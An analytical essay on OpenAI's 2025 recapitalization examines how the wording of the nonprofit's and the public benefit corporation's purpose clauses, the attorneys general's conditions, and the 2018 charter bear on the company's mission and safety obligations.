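# Mission and safety language in OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

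## OpenAI's structure before October 2025 and the deal that changed it

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. From 2019, a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control did most of OpenAI's work. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization, in which investors, employees and the nonprofit exchanged their old ownership interests for shares in a new company. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation). The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC (the PBC), a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public benefit alongside profit. Both have the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

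The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have sued to stop the deal, but both agreed not to object in return for written conditions about the mission, safety and control. Before the deal, the nonprofit's directors managed the whole business and were formally required to put the mission first in everything. Now the mission comes first only where specific clauses require it, so much depends on how those clauses are worded.

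### Purpose clauses and attorneys general

People form a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state. The certificate's purpose clause defines what the corporation is for. In an ordinary company, the clause usually allows any lawful business and gets little attention. It matters more in a charity, because a charity has no owners and its directors owe their loyalty and care to that purpose.

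OpenAI's founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on 8 December 2015, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025) against Elon Musk. Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival AI company, has sued OpenAI. The purpose clause in force by 2025 committed the corporation to AGI that benefits all of humanity and ruled out private gain. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, published an open letter on the clause's legal effect. According to the letter, if directors approve a transaction that clearly threatens the charitable purpose, the act is *ultra vires* (beyond the corporation's powers) and not binding, even if no director had a personal interest in it.

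Shareholders of a business can go to court when its directors neglect its purpose. OpenAI, Inc. has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries, all of humanity, cannot sue as a group. State law gives the job to the attorney general instead. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explained that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits.

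California can also claim authority over OpenAI, Inc., although it is a Delaware corporation. A state law on charitable trusts makes the attorney general responsible for supervising out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that asked California to investigate OpenAI, noted that the attorney general may sue to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes.

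### The public benefit corporation

Delaware authorized public benefit corporations in 2013. These are for-profit companies with ordinary stockholders, but their certificates of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

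The duty to balance interests does not rank them, so a board can favor the public benefit in one decision and the stockholders in the next. Delaware law protects either choice if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares, or at least $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over the balance. Members of the public cannot, even if the company exists to benefit them.

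For thirteen years no Delaware court ruled on what these duties mean. The first decision came on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the case for practitioners. A privately held public benefit corporation needed money, and its board accepted financing that could raise two investors' stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation must still balance all three interests when they sell control, whereas directors of an ordinary company must seek the best value for stockholders. It then applied the statutory protection and dismissed the claims.

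Under the ruling, directors of OpenAI's PBC need not treat the stockholders' return as the final goal. But a board that favored profit could rely on the same protection as one that favored the mission. The mission-only rule departs from this default by requiring PBC directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

### The capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025

In its early years, OpenAI relied on $137 million in cash donations, plus cloud computing credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By 2019, its leaders had concluded that building AGI would take roughly $10 billion, which donors would not supply.

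OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company named OpenAI LP on 11 March of that year. A limited liability company later replaced it. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a multiple that each negotiated in advance. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap would limit returns only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. Its founders expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, it would create far more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

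The nonprofit controlled the for-profit company through OpenAI GP LLC, a separate entity that it wholly owned and that had the power to manage the company directly. In a second letter to the attorneys general, sent in May 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) emphasized how this differed from the control a large shareholder has. Shareholders elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions, but they don't make the company's decisions as a manager does.

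The company also had a duty to the mission and to OpenAI's 2018 charter. Under its operating agreement, the contract among its owners that sets out how it runs, this duty would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." OpenAI never published the whole agreement, but it put this notice on its website. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract for one of its investment vehicles, begins with nearly the same words and a warning that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to.

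As further safeguards, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Because the nonprofit's directors managed the business, an attorney general's supervision of them could in principle extend to any business decision they made.

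On paper the board had complete authority over management, but it could not always use that authority in practice. In November 2023 the directors removed Altman, then reinstated him the same month after virtually all of OpenAI's employees had sided with him.

### The plan of December 2024 and the reversal of May 2025

OpenAI was under financial pressure to change its structure. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless it became a more conventional company, according to The Fletcher School. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers later told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because the structure offered no traditional, easily understood equity. But the economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, argued that capping returns at 100 times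 the investment does not really limit anyone's ability to raise funds.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI planned to turn the nonprofit itself into a for-profit corporation. The public learned of the review around the turn of the year, when Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported on a brief that Jennings had filed in Musk's lawsuit. Her office hired outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis to analyze the transaction. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) reported that his investigation had lasted a year and a half by October 2025, so it would have begun in the spring of 2024.

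OpenAI (2024) published its first restructuring plan on 27 December. A public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business," and the nonprofit would receive shares in it, hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI gave two main reasons for the change: investors providing capital on the scale it needed wanted ordinary stock, and the board could not directly consider the interests of those financing the mission under the existing structure.

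The plan would have left the nonprofit rich but with no say over AGI. The Bloomberg Law commentary *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) observed that the plan took away the nonprofit's powers and also released the operating company from its duty to the nonprofit's purposes. It argued that a charity may abandon its purposes only under specific conditions, which OpenAI probably did not meet. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and Not For Private Gain sent its open letter to both attorneys general. The letter's central claim was that no amount of money could serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control over one of the world's leading AI companies.

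On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) changed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control and also become a large shareholder. Bret Taylor, the board chair, wrote that the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. Jennings's office more directly credited "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. In the same announcement, OpenAI dropped the profit caps. Altman explained that caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but made less sense with many strong AGI companies.

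OpenAI had restored nonprofit control to its plan and dropped the profit caps, but it had not offered to keep the old duty to put the mission first. In their letter of 15 May to California, its lawyers insisted that the deal was not a "conversion" and that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors. Yet they described those directors' duty as the ordinary statutory one of balancing three interests. Not For Private Gain had identified this gap a few days earlier. A director appointed by the nonprofit has the same legal duty as one appointed by investors. If that duty is to balance the three interests, the nonprofit can fire directors who put profit ahead of the mission, but their replacements might feel bound to make the same choice.

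### The agreements of October 2025

The negotiations that followed were about terms. OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion and presented this as a match for the nonprofit's continuing control. In September the attorneys general sent the board a harsh letter about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and violent delusions. Obsolete reported that they told the board OpenAI's charitable mission itself required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this. The two officials evidently understood the mission to cover harm from current products as well as the arrival of AGI.

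OpenAI gave California formal notice of the revised transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025. On 27 October, the parties entered into the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) (the California memorandum). On 28 October, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement), and OpenAI filed the PBC's certificate and closed the recapitalization.

The conditions in the two documents largely match. The Foundation keeps the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and can remove them. The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must follow the mission-only rule. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Bonta also obtained a commitment that both organizations would keep their headquarters in California, unless doing so conflicts with the boards' legal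 duties or the Foundation's ability to advance the mission.

Microsoft, the largest outside investor, could also have blocked the deal. OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement on 28 October. Fortune reported that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models that reach AGI. The earlier contract did not give Microsoft access to AGI, which left open the possibility that the nonprofit would not sell it at all.

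According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held a 26 percent stake in the PBC at closing, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

Whether the deal was a good outcome depends on what it is compared with. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) found it substantially better than the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with only a minority shareholder's powers. The statement also found it clearly worse than the 2019 structure, because the nonprofit gave up direct management of the business and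 its right to profits above the caps. The comparison with 2019 is more telling because OpenAI actually had that structure, while the December plan was only a proposal.

### The documents and their force

The documents behind the deal differ in legal force. A statute is binding law, a certificate of incorporation binds the corporation and its directors, and a contract binds its parties. A public statement is not binding by itself, although a contract can create duties concerning it.

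| Document | What it is | Public or not |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations | Binding law | Public |
| The Foundation's certificate of incorporation | Founding document; binds its directors | Public |
| The PBC's certificate of incorporation, 28 October 2025 | Founding document; binds its directors | Public |
| The California memorandum, 27 October 2025 | Contract between OpenAI, Inc. and California's attorney general | Public |
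| The Delaware statement, 28 October 2025 | The attorney general's decision not to object, on conditions that OpenAI accepted | Public |
| The charter, 2018 | Public statement of principles | Public |
| OpenAI's announcements and the attorneys general's press releases | Public statements | Public |
| Operating agreement of the capped-profit company | Contract | Unpublished, apart from extracts |
| Written consent of the nonprofit's board, 15 September 2024 | Board resolution on the Safety and Security Committee's authority | Unpublished |
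| Agreement on the committee's approval right | Contract between the Foundation and the PBC | Unpublished; California's attorney general receives a copy |
| Support and Services Agreement | Contract on the staff, technology and services that the PBC owes the Foundation | Unpublished |

Obsolete obtained a copy of the PBC's certificate and posted it on the day of the closing, but the documents that matter most for safety are unpublished. The California memorandum defines the committee's authority partly by reference to the written consent of September 2024, and it leaves the committee's right to approve the PBC's actions to a separate contract. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to release the consent and the relevant contract language. Without them, outsiders can read the promise that the committee must approve the PBC's actions on safety and security,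 but they cannot check which actions OpenAI includes.

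## The purpose clauses of 2015, 2020 and 2025 compared

The committee's papers are unpublished, but purpose clauses are public filings. OpenAI's nonprofit filed its first in December 2015 and rewrote it in April 2020. The PBC filed its own in October 2025. Much of the argument over whether OpenAI abandoned safety starts with how people paraphrase the nonprofit's purpose. OpenAI, its critics and Delaware's attorney general have all used the word "safe" in their paraphrases, but the filed sentence doesn't contain it.

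### The certificate of December 2015

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), with which the nonprofit registered as a charity in California, includes the original certificate. The certificate's third article gives the corporation the specific purpose of funding the research, development and distribution of technology related to AI. Taken literally, that describes a grant-maker rather than a laboratory, although a closing sentence let the corporation do anything lawful for a nonprofit that furthered its purposes. The article names "the public" as the beneficiary and does not mention AGI, humanity or safety.

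The clause also loosely committed OpenAI to publishing its work. The corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable." To open-source software is to release its code for anyone to use and modify. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" allow exceptions, so a board could have withheld one dangerous model without breaking the clause, though a decision to publish nothing would have been harder to justify.

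The certificate was much stricter about money. The corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person," and the fifth article irrevocably dedicates its property to the purposes stated in the third. No director, officer or other private person may benefit from its net income or assets. If the corporation dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

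In describing its activities on the registration form it gave a regulator in 2017, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. Its binding purpose clause did not contain that safety goal. The form and the clause are easy to confuse. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) describes the nonprofit's property as irrevocably dedicated to safe AI research, but neither article of the certificate contains the word "safe".

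### The rewriting of April 2020

On 23 April 2020, about a year after OpenAI set up its capped-profit company, the nonprofit amended its certificate. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent to California's attorney general, quotes most of the new clause from a court brief by Delaware's attorney general.

The 2020 amendment changed the specific purpose from an activity to an outcome, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity," and made conducting or funding AI research one way of pursuing it. A board could consider the 2015 purpose fulfilled by the research it had funded. Under the 2020 wording, research counts only if it serves the outcome, and the board may equally work on policy, help another developer or withhold a system.

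That freedom makes the clause harder to enforce. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observed that such a broad mission could presumably include any number of activities. An attorney general could easily show that a luxury purchase for the directors' personal use falls outside the mission, but it would be much harder to show that building another data center does.

The beneficiary also widened from the public to all of humanity. The board therefore has no basis for favoring people because they are Americans or paying customers, although the clause sets no standard for how evenly the benefits must be distributed.

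A new sentence mentioned safety for the first time. Under it, the corporation "may also" support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely, studies of AI's effects on society, and research on safety policy. Safety research is now clearly within the nonprofit's purpose, but the word "may" means the board is not obliged to support any.

The new clause replaced the open-source language with a statement that the corporation "will seek to distribute" the resulting technology for the public benefit, again "when applicable." Distribution can mean a subscription or paid access to a model whose code stays secret, so the new wording fits the business that OpenAI later built.

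The petitioners called this change an illegal diversion of charitable assets to benefit investors. They argued that donors who gave before the amendment gave to the old purpose, and that a charity may not use their money, or products developed with it, for a significantly different one. The petitioners granted that there is reason for concern about open-source AI, which weakens their claim that profit drove the change. The hedges in the 2015 sentence weaken it further, since OpenAI never promised to publish everything. OpenAI did not discuss open source in its reply of 15 May 2025. It answered the charge of diversion in general terms, saying that the charity's assets consisted mainly of its stake in the capped-profit company and that nobody had diverted that stake to private uses.

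The amendment kept the sentence on private gain, which Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes from the April 2020 text. The petitioners and OpenAI disagree about how much it forbids. The petitioners argued that federal tax law bars private interests from reaping significant commercial benefits from a charity's operations. OpenAI replied that a charity may advance its mission through a business that also enriches employees and investors, as long as the charity stays in control. It cited the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes Firefox and has earned money from partners such as Google. In OpenAI's view, the sentence bars the nonprofit from giving its own money to insiders but allows it to control a company that enriches investors.

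### The clauses after October 2025

The recapitalization left the 2020 purpose in place. Under paragraph 3 of the California Department of Justice's memorandum, the PBC's mission will be "identical" to the Foundation's, and the Foundation's mission "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation" will remain its mission "as of the Recapitalization." The last phrase covers the moment of the deal and does not prevent later changes to the text.

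Delaware's condition is slightly different. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, the PBC's mission must match the Foundation's "current" mission, which will stay in place after the deal. The difference would matter if the Foundation ever amended its purpose. Delaware's wording ties the PBC to the mission of October 2025, while California's could be read to require the PBC to adopt the Foundation's new mission. The California memorandum requires notice before the Foundation agrees to a change in the PBC's mission, but its list of required notices does not include a change in the Foundation's own mission.

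The PBC's mission is in Article III of its certificate, headed "Public Benefit". The PBC cannot amend this article without the Foundation's written approval. According to Not For Private Gain, the certificate makes the charitable mission the PBC's public benefit, and the second paragraph of Article III contains the mission-only rule. Not For Private Gain and the memorandum both describe the article but do not quote it in full, so the last column of the table is second-hand.

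| | Nonprofit's certificate, December 2015 | Nonprofit's certificate, April 2020; mission kept in October 2025 | PBC's Article III, October 2025, as described by Not For Private Gain and the California memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity or aim | "provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology | "ensure" that AGI benefits humanity, including by "conducting and/or funding" AI research | The Foundation's mission |
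| Beneficiary | "the public" | "all of humanity"; the resulting technology "will benefit the public" | All of humanity; Delaware law adds stockholders and other people affected |
| Safety | Nothing | The corporation "may also" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology | Mission-only rule on safety and security issues |
| Open-sourcing | Will "seek to open source technology" when applicable | Nothing | Nothing described |
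| Distribution | One of the things to fund | Will "seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit when applicable | Nothing described |
| Private gain | "not organized for the private gain of any person" | Same ban | Allowed; the PBC has stockholders |

The word "identical" cannot apply to the nonprofit's whole purpose clause, because that clause rules out private gain and the PBC has stockholders. The two organizations certainly share the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Whether they also share the sentence about safe development depends on how much of the clause counts as "the Mission," a capitalized term that the memorandum defines only by reference to the certificate.

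Even the shared sentence constrains the PBC less, because its directors normally balance the mission against other interests. OpenAI's website describes the PBC as "required to advance its stated mission," which is a stronger duty than balancing.

OpenAI could have written something more specific. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* urged it to define in the PBC's certificate what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit all of humanity. But adding a definition to the PBC's mission alone would have made it differ from the Foundation's. By promising identical missions, OpenAI preserved the old wording, including its vagueness.

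Anthropic, a rival AI developer, is also a public benefit corporation. In its 2021 certificate, its stated public benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI for the improvement of humanity (quoted in Willison, 2026). "Responsibly" is vague as well, but it describes how the company has to work, while OpenAI's mission sentence describes only a result.

### Whether OpenAI removed safety from its mission

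*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. The evidence comes from the nonprofit's annual tax return, Form 990, on which organizations briefly describe their "mission or most significant activities." The nonprofit can reword that description every year, but it has to file an amendment with Delaware to change its purpose clause.

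OpenAI often reworded the description of its mission in its tax returns. In the returns for 2016 to 2020, its goal was to advance digital intelligence, and it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology." OpenAI dropped a line about sharing its plans openly from the return for 2018. In 2021 the mission became building general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, and in 2022 OpenAI inserted "safely" before "benefits." OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 kept that wording. In the return for 2024, released in November 2025, OpenAI cut the description to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

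Of the earlier filings listed in Gioino's article, only those for 2022 and 2023 contain the word "safely", although all of them contain "safe". The article nevertheless says that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing.

OpenAI removed safety language from its tax return but not from its legal purpose. The return's new line repeats the main sentence of the April 2020 certificate, which predates the recapitalization by more than five years. Neither that sentence nor its 2015 predecessor contained "safe" or "safely." The nonprofit's purpose clause gained safety wording in 2020, through the permission added that year.

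The same return also dropped OpenAI's description of itself, used until 2023, as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The article does not comment on this deletion. The phrase was not in the 2015 certificate either, but its removal fits the restructuring more closely than the removal of "safely" does.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School, first noticed the change. He argues that because neither the Foundation's mission nor the PBC's explicitly mentions safety, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. He is right about the mission sentence, regardless of when the word disappeared. An attorney general who objected to a careless release could not point to a duty of safety in that sentence. The state would have to show that the release made AGI less likely to benefit humanity, and the board would respond by listing the release's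 benefits.

There are good replies to Ebrahim's objection, but a narrower form of it holds. It is hard to read "benefits all of humanity" as allowing mass harm, and both attorneys general told the board in September 2025 that the mission itself required safe deployment. Safety wording outside the mission sentence also binds OpenAI, above all in the mission-only rule. But that rule refers directors back to the mission and sets no standard for how much risk is too much, so a director who sincerely believes that humanity gains from a quick release can follow the rule and vote for the release.

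OpenAI says that its wording and approach changed but its goal did not. In a passage that Gioino quotes, the company wrote that it had "rephrased" its mission and would pursue it mainly by trying to "build safe AGI" and sharing the benefits widely. The certificates support OpenAI on one point, since the current phrasing goes back to at least 2020. But OpenAI describes safety here as part of its plan for achieving the mission, not as part of the mission, and a board can change its plan without amending a certificate.

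The Delaware attorney general's press release of 28 October 2025 includes safe development in OpenAI's mission, whereas the 2020 text only permits the corporation to support it. The press release gives the mission in its usual form, then adds "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology," and dates this mission to the nonprofit's incorporation in 2015. The 2015 certificate mentions neither AGI nor safety. In the 2020 text, the word "including" introduces AI research, and safe development comes in the next sentence, among the things the corporation "may also" support.

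This matters because Kathy Jennings, the attorney general, represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, and her office's release refers to a "public safety mission." An official who takes that view is unlikely to accept the defense that safety is optional. If safe development is part of the mission, the rule that directors may consider only the mission would require them to consider whether the company is developing its models safely.

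A judge might not agree. According to the open letter, Delaware courts give a certificate its plain meaning and turn to outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California courts will consider outside evidence for any meaning the words can reasonably bear. Plenty of outside evidence supports a safety reading. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the capped-profit company described the mission as ensuring "the creation and adoption of safe and beneficial AGI," and Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that the directors' duty was to further "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial." But under Delaware's approach, Jennings would first have to explain why "may also" is ambiguous.

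### Building AGI or ensuring that it goes well

The other dispute is about the verb, specifically whether OpenAI's mission is to build AGI. The open letter of April 2025 acknowledged that OpenAI is trying to build AGI but argued that "building AGI is not its mission." On this reading, building AGI is a strategy that OpenAI chose because the organization that builds AGI is best placed to make it safe, and OpenAI must give up that strategy if it stops serving the purpose. The letter quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it." It also cites the 2018 charter, under which OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome.

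OpenAI's letter of 15 May 2025, which replied to the petition and not to the open letter, doesn't address this distinction. In some places it describes the mission as to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and in others as to "build" or "develop" such AGI. The second wording appears even in the sentence promising that the missions of the nonprofit and the PBC will stay the same.

The choice of verb affects how OpenAI can justify raising money. If its mission is to build AGI, a structure that attracts more capital needs little defense, because capital helps OpenAI build it. The board has more to show if the mission is to ensure a good outcome, because it must then explain why humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead than with someone else.

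The open letter questioned whether OpenAI could show this. It cited reports that the company had made its safety testing less thorough, and it accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to give 20 percent of its computing resources to the team working on AGI safety. It also anticipated the argument that an American company must build AGI before a Chinese one does, and suggested that OpenAI could in that case offer its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the US government.

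OpenAI's reply does argue for staying in the lead, though in a discussion of funding. The company warned that AGI could end up in the hands of a few powerful people and companies without a charitable mission, and that OpenAI would be less able to ensure that AGI is beneficial if it could not compete with them. Like the open letter, the reply treats building AGI as a means, and disagrees with the letter only about whether it works.

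The open letter also objected to that, arguing that the nonprofit's duty to humanity sets OpenAI apart from its competitors, so a restructuring that removes the duty also removes the reason to prefer OpenAI. The objection applied most strongly to the December 2024 plan. By the time OpenAI replied, it had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, but not to keep the mission above profit in every decision.

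The filed text supports the open letter. The 2020 clause requires the nonprofit to pursue an outcome and lists "conducting and/or funding" research as a means, so a nonprofit that only funded other people's research could satisfy it. The clause mentions developing the technology only in the "may also" sentence. OpenAI is therefore permitted but not required to build AGI. The clause also doesn't forbid racing to build it, so a board that honestly believes OpenAI can best protect humanity by leading AGI development is acting within the nonprofit's purpose.

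From 2021 to 2023, OpenAI's tax returns gave the mission as *building* general-purpose AI. The return for 2024, which drew criticism for dropping "safely," also dropped "build" and went back to the certificate's "ensure." On the choice between "build" and "ensure," the 2024 wording is closer to the critics' position than the earlier wording was.

The purpose also limits what the Foundation can do with its wealth. The open letter against the December 2024 plan argued that general charity in health care or education, however useful, would not advance OpenAI's specific purpose. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. After the recapitalization, the Foundation committed $25 billion to work on health and curing diseases and on technical solutions to AI resilience. The resilience work fits the 2020 clause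 easily. Health grants fit best if they spread the benefits of AI, because the clause lets the corporation support the distribution of the technology "and its associated benefits."

In November 2025 the coalition Not For Private Gain said it was now "unambiguous" that OpenAI's mission is to ensure AGI is built safely and for everyone's benefit, rather than to build it. The coalition based this on the attorneys general requiring the PBC to adopt the charter's principles, which include a commitment to stop competing with another developer and help it under certain conditions. That conclusion is too strong because, by the coalition's own account, the commitment would have to be in the PBC's certificate to bind the company legally, and it isn't. In the same statement, the coalition pointed to a March 2025 policy submission in which OpenAI interpreted the mission differently, emphasizing building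 AI that helps people solve hard problems. On that reading, making useful products would fulfill much of the mission.

The two readings also call for different measures of success. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and the first was still due in September 2026, when the Not For Private Gain coalition listed what it should contain. A company whose mission is to build and distribute AI can report on its models and users. In its May 2025 letter, OpenAI cited ChatGPT's more than 500 million users as evidence that it was delivering on its mission. The coalition instead asked for evidence about decisions, including when the Safety and Security Committee had delayed a release and what OpenAI had done to prepare in case it had to stop competing.

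## The 2018 charter and its place in the new structure

OpenAI's promise to stop competing under certain conditions comes from its charter, a short statement it published in 2018, before it had a for-profit arm. The purpose clause names the outcome OpenAI must pursue, and the charter sets out how it intends to do so. Both attorneys general made the charter part of their conditions in October 2025. Neither required OpenAI to put the charter in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it has less legal force than the mission.

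The name "charter" is confusing because lawyers also use it for a certificate of incorporation. The California memorandum uses the word in both senses, with "PBC Delaware charter" for the certificate and "OpenAI Charter" for the 2018 statement.

### The definition of AGI and the four principles

OpenAI begins the charter with its mission and its definition of AGI, which depends on the work a system can do, regardless of how dangerous the system is. A model that could design a pathogen but couldn't do most office jobs would not count as AGI. OpenAI did not specify how to measure "most economically valuable work" or who would decide that a system qualifies.

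The first of the charter's four principles is broadly distributed benefits. OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power." A board could cite these words to refuse a lawful, profitable contract with a government that wanted to use AGI to suppress its opponents. But "unduly" leaves OpenAI to decide how much concentration is too much.

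The same principle includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In 2018 this was close to the legal position, because OpenAI was a charity whose directors owed their loyalty to its purpose. Not For Private Gain quotes a similar explanation that Altman gave in 2017 for choosing a nonprofit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders."

The sentence still fits the Foundation. In paragraph 5 of its 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that the Foundation's directors owe duties to the mission and to its public beneficiaries. The sentence does not fit the PBC, whose directors must balance stockholders' interests against the mission except where the mission-only rule applies. Publishing the charter cannot change those directors' duties, which come from Delaware law and the certificate.

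OpenAI also promised to act diligently to minimize conflicts of interest "that could compromise broad benefit." *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, reported that Altman holds more than $2 billion in personal stakes across roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These stakes are the kind of conflict the promise was about, but they do not prove that OpenAI broke it, since directors can stay out of decisions that affect their own investments.

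The second principle, long-term safety, commits OpenAI to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and promoting its use across the field. It also includes the promise to stop competing. The third principle, technical leadership, conflicts with the second. It requires OpenAI to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. An executive who wants to train the next model sooner can cite that requirement, and OpenAI did not rank the four principles. The promise to stop is better read as an exception to technical leadership, because it covers one specific situation and OpenAI justifies its leadership only as a way to address AGI's impact on society.

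The fourth principle, cooperative orientation, commits OpenAI to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 these included publishing most of its AI research, but OpenAI warned that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. The warning came two years before OpenAI removed the open-source language from the nonprofit's purpose clause. This weakens the charge that OpenAI removed the language to benefit investors, but only for research that it withheld on safety grounds.

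### How the charter entered the 2025 deal

Until October 2025, the capped-profit company's operating agreement made the charter contractually binding within the company. OpenAI's December 2024 plan for a public benefit corporation did not mention the charter or its promise to stop competing, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025.

The attorneys general brought the charter back. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office, who told the Financial Times that the charter "was important to us" and "one of the key concessions that we got." The lawyer must have expected the charter to affect what the PBC does, because OpenAI had already had it on its website for seven years and would have conceded very little by leaving it there.

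The agreed wording is weaker than those remarks suggest. Under paragraph 4 of the California memorandum, the PBC "will publish" the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." The obligation is to publish, so on a narrow reading OpenAI complies by keeping the charter online, and the rest of the sentence only describes what the charter contains.

But the sentence can also be read more broadly. It is one of the memorandum's "Representations," OpenAI's statements about how the new structure would work. The California Attorney General relied on these statements in agreeing not to object, and understood that OpenAI would implement them. If the PBC does not use the charter's principles, OpenAI gave California an inaccurate account of the deal. The broader reading is more convincing, because the narrow one gives the words after "which" no effect.

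In its press release, the Delaware Department of Justice took the broader view that the commitment to an identical mission includes "the PBC using the principles" in the charter. Under that wording, OpenAI would break the condition if it kept the charter online but ignored its principles.

Delaware's formal condition probably resembles California's more closely than this comparison suggests, because the comparison relies on a press release, which shows how Jennings's office interprets the condition. Not For Private Gain cites paragraph 3 of the Delaware statement and paragraph 4 of the California memorandum for the same phrase about principles the PBC "will use." In a later report, Not For Private Gain (2026) summarized both paragraphs as a requirement to publish the charter.

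The California memorandum also leaves unclear which version of the charter applies. It refers to the charter "as published" on OpenAI's website, which could mean the version online in October 2025 or the current one. The approval and notice rules that protect the PBC's stated mission do not cover the charter. If OpenAI deleted the promise to stop competing, California would have to argue that the October 2025 version still applied.

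### Why the charter is not in the PBC's certificate

The attorneys general had the mission-only rule written into the PBC's certificate, where it binds the directors. They accepted publication of the charter, though they could have asked for more. The memorandum does not explain why they treated the two differently.

One likely reason is that OpenAI did not draft the charter as a legal text. It left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and described only what the trigger "might" be, so a court would struggle to apply the promise. Another likely reason is that OpenAI restructured to make itself easier to invest in, and a certificate that could require it to abandon its main business and help a competitor would have had the opposite effect.

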